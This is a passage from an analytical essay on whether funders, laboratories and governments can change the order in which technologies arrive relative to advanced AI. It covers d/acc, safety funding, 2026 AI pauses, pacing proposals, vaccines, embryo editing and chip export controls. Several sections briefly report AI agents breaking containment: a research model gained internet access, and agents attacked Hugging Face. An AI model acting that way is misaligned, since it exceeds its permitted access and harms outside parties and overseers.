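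Decentralisation addresses Nielsen's question about who holds a technology. Before writing the essay, Buterin ran online polls about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use. Respondents overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, whichever of three monopolists he named. The respondents aren't representative of the public, but the result suggests that distrust of monopolies doesn't depend much on who the monopolist is.

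Defensive acceleration still requires forecasts, though. Its supporters listed neurotechnology among defensive technologies for a summit where Buterin (2024) presented *The d/acc Vision*, even though brain-computer interfaces are one of Nielsen's disputed cases. Cryptography's value as a defence also depends on what other technologies exist. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's concern that AI could undermine the systems that protect blockchains and private messages.

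Buterin (2026) applies the approach to AI companies in his latest statement, *Contra Scott on SURA*. He criticises "Plan C", which the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep possible. Under this plan, companies that care about alignment would build the most powerful AI as far ahead of their rivals as they could. They would pause just before it became dangerous, work on its safety and release it at the last moment before the others caught up.

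Buterin uses Alexander's distinction between symmetric and asymmetric weapons. A symmetric weapon, such as violence, works equally well for good and bad people, while an asymmetric one, such as honest debate, favours people who are right. He considers racing ahead the opposite of an asymmetric weapon, since any company can tell itself that it is the responsible one. If several companies did so, they would end up racing one another, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Buterin would instead distribute defensive AI tools widely. He also suggests dividing a model's weights between countries so that no single organisation controls them all.

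Buterin's test, whether a policy would still be good if everyone adopted it, is useful because nobody has to decide in advance who is trustworthy. Bostrom's 2002 paper did require that decision, because it treated developments that helped attack and defence equally as advantageous if "countries we identify as responsible" made them. Air cleaning passes Buterin's test easily. AI that finds software flaws is harder to judge, because giving it to every defender may also give it to every attacker. Buterin is sympathetic to companies that release their models' weights, but nobody can take back a model that people have downloaded. He says he has only "medium confidence" in his views.

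### Which judgements hold up?

Some policies look good under most assumptions. Bostrom thought peace, international cooperation and democratic traditions would help in "almost all scenarios". But he also thought a million dollars could greatly increase research on existential risks, while the same sum would do very little for peace. Policies that look good under most assumptions may therefore achieve little for the money.

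The table applies Nielsen's criticism to some of the main judgements about order.

| Judgement | What could reverse it | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air lowers risk | very little, since it is hard to use as a weapon | well |
| Vaccines lower risk | an attacker vaccinating its own side first | fairly well |
| Fixing software flaws before release lowers risk | attackers finding the flaws first | fairly well |
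| Better tests of alignment methods lower risk | people trusting a test that misses the dangerous cases | fairly well |
| Superintelligence should come before nanotechnology | the superintelligence being unaligned | only if alignment succeeds |
| Superintelligence should come soon | haste raising AI's risk from 10 to more than 18 percent, in the example above | poorly |
| Emulation should come before AI designed from scratch | emulation research being likely to produce neuromorphic AI first | poorly |
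| Brain-computer interfaces lower risk | one company or government controlling them | poorly |
| A missile shield lowers risk | the rival's missiles being vulnerable to a first strike | poorly |

Only one of the judgements that hold up at least fairly well, the one about tests, is about making alignment easier. The others are about protecting against particular dangers. Emulation and interfaces might do more for alignment, but their effect depends on how people use them, which is much harder to predict.

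Nielsen recommends that independent people with different perspectives regularly reassess whether a technology still reduces risk, and suggests that prediction markets might help. A funder of brain mapping, for example, could pay for the work in stages and ask outside reviewers at each stage whether AI companies were using the results. If they were, the funder could stop funding the work before the next stage.

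## How much can laboratories, funders and governments change the order?

People who want another technology to arrive before advanced AI can either speed up that technology or slow down AI. Anyone with money can try to speed up a technology, but slowing down AI requires power over the companies that build it. In 2026 the US government and OpenAI both used that power, though only for days or weeks at a time.

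### How the money compares

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion in total on data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*).

AI safety gets far less, but its funding is growing fast. The largest funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates giving by 13 funders this year at a total of about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. That sum counts some money twice because funders give to one another, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Governments contribute too. Britain's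 AI Security Institute has assembled £27 million for alignment research, partly from AI companies.

Brain-computer interfaces attract private investors because medical devices can make a profit. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, and Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026.

Embryo editing has had more trouble raising money. The San Francisco company Preventive raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. But another company, Bootstrap Bio, closed late that year because it couldn't raise more money. Its founder, Chase Denecke, says few venture investors understand the technology or how it could become a business, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Donors haven't made up the shortfall.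 The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on AI risk, planned to give $2 million to $4 million in a 2026 round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", a theme that covers more than genetics.

Verification is also short of money. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for devices that could secure AI models and check compliance with agreements. IFP, an American think tank, wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, at least $84 million a year, with verification as one of its tasks.

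| Purpose | Amount | How long the five companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 13 funders, 2026 | about $1.85 billion | 20 hours |
| Interfaces: Neuralink's 2025 round | $650 million | 7 hours |
| Interfaces: Merge Labs' 2026 round | about $250 million | 2.6 hours |
| Biosecurity, Coefficient Giving, 2026 so far | more than $150 million | 1.6 hours |
| CAISI's proposed yearly budget | at least $84 million | 53 minutes |
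| Embryo editing: Preventive's 2025 round | nearly $30 million | 19 minutes |
| Verification hardware: Longview's call | $2–10 million | 1–6 minutes |
| Enhancement: Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round | $2–4 million | 1–3 minutes |

These amounts aren't strictly comparable, because some are yearly budgets and others are single investments that must last several years. A dollar also buys different things in different fields. Much of the $828 billion pays for machines that will serve ordinary customers, while $10 million can support a small research team for years.

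### When a small sum moves a date

Extra money brings a technology forward only if a lack of money is delaying a necessary step, and only by as much as the money shortens that step. It doesn't help while the next step is delayed by a shortage of people, a pending regulatory decision or the time it takes for a child to turn 18.

AI safety research is limited partly by a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Tripling the budget therefore won't triple the research, but money can help recruit people. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first talking to its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Coefficient Giving also thinks money is worth more today than in two years,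 because new organisations need time to hire and plan.

Verification is probably the best example of a technology that a little funding could bring forward. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would require them to put special-purpose hardware in data centres and build another data centre that both sides trust. Most of this is engineering that could start now, and very little money has gone into it so far.

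Extra money does less to speed up embryo editing. If Bootstrap Bio had raised another $30 million, it might have learned sooner how to edit embryos safely, but it would still have faced legal bans, and any children would still have needed decades to grow up. These companies can also fail for reasons other than a lack of money. Manhattan Genomics, a competitor, dissolved after its founders disagreed about where to operate, and returned its remaining capital to investors.

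### Do funders give up on enhancement too soon?

One advocate of reproductive genetics complains that funders have told him several times that they won't support it because advanced AI will arrive too soon for it to matter. He thinks they are probably being inconsistent. He argues that even if they put the chance of advanced AI within 20 years at 90 percent, they should care whether the right number is 90 or 40.

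Suppose verification needs three more years of engineering, while enhancement needs eight years of laboratory work and then 25 years for the children to grow up, or 33 years in all. A donor can double the speed of the engineering or the laboratory work, but not of growing up. Doubling the speed cuts verification to 1.5 years and enhancement to 29. If the chance of advanced AI arriving is the same every year, and the probability that it has not arrived after 20 years is *q*, then a technology needing *t* years has a *q*^(*t*/20) chance of arriving before advanced AI.

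| Chance of advanced AI within 20 years | Verification comes first | Enhanced researchers come first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 71%, rising to 84% with the donation | 2.2%, rising to 3.5% |
| 40% | 93%, rising to 96% | 43%, rising to 48% |

The advocate is right that the number matters. At 90 percent, the donation adds 13 percentage points to verification's chance of coming first and 1.3 to enhancement's. At 40 percent, it adds 3.6 points to verification's chance and 4.6 to enhancement's, so a donor who thought both technologies equally useful would slightly prefer enhancement.

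The Forecasting Research Institute's median superforecaster expected AI to outperform professionals by 2047, which is closer to the 40 percent case. Funders who refuse are in effect siding with people at AI companies, many of whom expect it much sooner. I wouldn't call that unreasonable after the progress of 2026, but it is a bet, and they should be able to state their odds. The calculation also leaves out price, and doubling the pace of research on lab-grown eggs might cost far more than doubling the pace of verification work.

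### What happened to AI development in 2026

The year's first delay came on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind its testing framework disclaims one. The withdrawal delayed customers more than research, because taking a model off the market doesn't stop a company from training the next one.

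On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". IFP counts more than 1,300 signatories. They wanted governments to have the option of a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) argues for developing verification tools for the same reason.

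OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes changes that may matter more than the 11-day pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

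In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow development more systematically. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

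### Weeks against years

None of these delays is long enough by itself for another major technology to arrive first. The table compares Amodei's longest wait with the time each technology might still need, using estimates from earlier sections where they exist.

| Technology | Time needed | Number of 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine for a new virus, at the speed of the Covid-19 vaccines | 11 months | 4 |
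| Verification of data centres | about 3 years | 12 |
| First human brain emulation | about 22 years | 89 |
| Approved brain-computer interface, at the pace of cochlear implants | about 25 years | 101 |
| Children conceived in late 2027 reaching 25 | about 27 years | 110 |

Amodei's wait would apply to every much stronger model, though, so the delays would add up. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build. A 90-day wait would stretch that to nine months, slowing progress by a third. In the simple race model, capability work would then take 30 years instead of 20, as long as safety work takes. A 60-day wait would stretch capability work to about 27 years, so advanced AI would still arrive before the safety work was finished.

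A fixed wait also slows progress more as AI automates research. If a generation took only one month to build, a 90-day wait would make it take four. The wait would therefore slow progress most when people had the least time to react. But the law's definition of a step matters more than the length of the wait, because a company could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "much stronger", or by making each step as large as possible.

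### Objections to slowing down

IFP warns that slowing AI down could delay economic growth and cures for diseases, and that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many different policies. It also considers the evidence of danger incomplete. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, and METR predicts in a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of the tasks involved by 2032. But as of August, the research group Epoch AI had seen no recent acceleration in AI capabilities in its own tests.

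IFP would therefore slow only the activities that cross a danger threshold, which experts would set in advance. Companies would move people and computing power from those activities to safety research, defences or useful applications. This answers much of the objection about cost, since customers could get better products from existing models in the meantime. However, the experts who know most about the danger work for the companies that the threshold would restrict.

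Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Large AI companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and risk assessments more easily than small ones, and a government with power to block training might favour companies it likes. The objection is weaker against the 60-to-90-day wait, which would mainly restrict whoever had the strongest models and give followers time to catch up. The same law could favour large companies in some provisions and restrict them in others, so it makes sense to judge the provisions separately.

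### Covid-19 vaccines: money as an accelerator

The Covid-19 vaccines are the strongest recent evidence that governments can make a technology arrive sooner. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020. In May, the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which committed more than $10 billion to vaccines. It paid companies to manufacture doses while trials were still testing whether they worked. American regulators authorised two vaccines in December, 11 months after the genome was published. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

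Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 vaccination prevented between 14.4 million and 19.8 million deaths in its first year. At the pace of earlier vaccine development, nobody would have had a vaccine that year, so almost all of this benefit came from speed.

Public money was only partly responsible. Pfizer and BioNTech finished first without American funding for development, though the US government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for nearly $2 billion and Germany had supported BioNTech. The money also paid for only the last stage of a long project. Scientists had worked on mRNA for decades, and they had learned from earlier research on related coronaviruses how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines use.

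More money also could not shorten every step. American regulators wanted a median of two months of follow-up after the final dose. The trials had to run until enough volunteers had caught the disease, so they finished quickly partly because infections were so common.

Verification has some of the same advantages. Prototypes exist, engineers can test whether they work, and governments could order hardware in advance, as they did with vaccines. Brain emulation and strong genetic enhancement still require basic discoveries, so advance orders would achieve much less.

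### Heritable genome editing: restraint without a perfect ban

Heritable genome editing tests whether people can hold back a technology that is already possible. He Jiankui's experiments led to the birth of three gene-edited children, the first two in 2018. No other such births are publicly known, although the tools have improved greatly since then.

Scientists and governments both contributed to this restraint. Undark (2026) reports that professional bodies and national academies have largely agreed that the science is too immature and its social effects too uncertain. In 2025, three organisations for gene and cell therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium. China's criminal ban and Congress's block on trials reinforce this caution. Eriona Hysolli, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, says uncertainty about regulation may also discourage investment, and one venture capitalist cited ethics as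 a reason not to invest.

It is hard to say how many years the restraint has added. Editing remains unsafe, so most doctors would probably have waited anyway, and parents who want to avoid an inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. People who broke the rules would have gained little and risked prison. A company that broke a limit on AI might gain billions of dollars, so the same mixture of disapproval and patchy law would probably restrain AI companies for much less time.

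The restraint is also incomplete. Before it closed, Bootstrap Bio may have been planning trials in Honduras to avoid American rules, according to Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Denecke expected the first customers to be parents who travelled to countries with looser rules on IVF. This case is bad news for people who want enhanced researchers before advanced AI, because governments have delayed the technology those people want to speed up.

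### Chip-making machines: delay through a monopoly

Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. In 2018 the United States began pressing for restrictions on sales to China, and ASML never delivered the machine that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had ordered. Later rules extended the restrictions to some older machines. People in the industry have told Nielsen that ASML's lead is enormous, and he thinks replicating it might take well over a decade.

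China's progress in chips suggests a smaller effect at first. SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019, about four years after the Taiwanese leader TSMC reached a similar stage. In 2023, a Huawei phone contained a 7-nanometre SMIC chip, about five years after TSMC had started making chips of that class, so SMIC's lag had grown by only about a year. SMIC made the 7-nanometre chip by using older machines to print each layer several times, which costs more and wastes more chips.

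The restrictions probably matter more for later generations, because repeated printing gets harder as the patterns shrink. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine but hadn't yet made working chips with it. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If they are right, China will have gone without these machines for more than a decade after the first restrictions, though it might have wanted its own machines even with free trade.

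China also had time to prepare. ASML's sales there more than tripled between 2022 and 2024 as customers bought machines that the rules still allowed. A government that announces limits gradually can therefore bring forward some of the purchases it wants to prevent.

Of the three cases, this one is the most relevant to delaying AI, because it involves computing power and the delay has lasted years. IFP recommends tightening the controls to extend the American lead. But a longer lead only gives the leading country the option of slowing down, and advanced AI will arrive just as soon if its companies use the time to race one another.

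### When rivals take over the work

Slowing one laboratory delays the field only by the work that rivals don't take over. Suppose a laboratory does a quarter of all frontier research and stops for a year. If rivals make up 80 percent of the lost work by hiring its staff and winning its customers, the field loses a twentieth of a year's progress, or about 18 days. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's 11-day pause would have delayed the field by about half a day.

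Embryo editing provides a small example of substitution. Within months of Manhattan Genomics dissolving, its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the new company as testing its technology on cells. Preventive is also still working, and the screening company Nucleus pays for editing research at Columbia University and hopes to sell the result. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov says with regret that nobody can stop these companies. Still, each closure may delay the field, because a new company has to raise money, hire people and repeat experiments.

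Substitution also limits what a single government can do. Gan estimates that a rival starting six months behind would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. That would be long enough for several of Amodei's waits, but not for the three years that verification may need. The limit is much looser if the leader controls something its rivals can't replace, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

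### Commercial motive

In 2002, Bostrom expressed doubts about banning profitable technologies, especially ones that need no rare materials or large factories. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. He says the locks on his house won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also points out that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear power so expensive to develop that companies never built them, even though no law directly banned them.

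Frontier AI is unusual because it is very profitable to pursue but needs enormous factories. Governments can limit those factories, though companies will resist because of the profits. By contrast, a small laboratory can edit embryos almost anywhere, but so far few people will pay for it. More people might if editing became safe, since its supporters hope to bring the cost down to about $5,000 an embryo.

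Investors may affect the date of advanced AI more than any of the 2026 pauses did. Four of the five companies in Quiroz-Gutierrez's total invested more in the third quarter than they generated in cash, and some are looking to borrow. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. If lenders and shareholders lost patience, companies might postpone data centres for years. But companies that have borrowed heavily need new products to sell, which makes a voluntary pause harder.

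A fall in AI shares would hurt safety work as well. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' share prices. A market crash might therefore slow both capability and safety work, in which case the ratio between them, which decides the race, might hardly change.

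### Second-guessing other people's reactions

Anyone trying to change the order has to predict how others will respond. For example, export controls may encourage China to build its own machines, so a government can weigh that risk against the delay it expects.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned about a different kind of prediction, which he called a second-guessing argument. Someone making such an argument assumes that other people are irrational and claims that playing on their biases will get a better response than an honest case would. In one version, people should welcome small disasters because these frighten society into preparing for large ones, much as a vaccine trains the immune system. Bostrom described these arguments without endorsing them, and doubted that anyone could predict what would become of a manipulative message in public debate.

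Frightening incidents did change behaviour in 2026, which gives this version some support. OpenAI's September pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and after another containment failure. But the pause lasted 11 days, and a policy of hoping for accidents gives no control over how severe they are.

IFP worries that public reaction to visible harm from automated research could produce hasty laws, and gives the example of a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow the dangerous research, but it would also take computing power away from people working on safety and defence.
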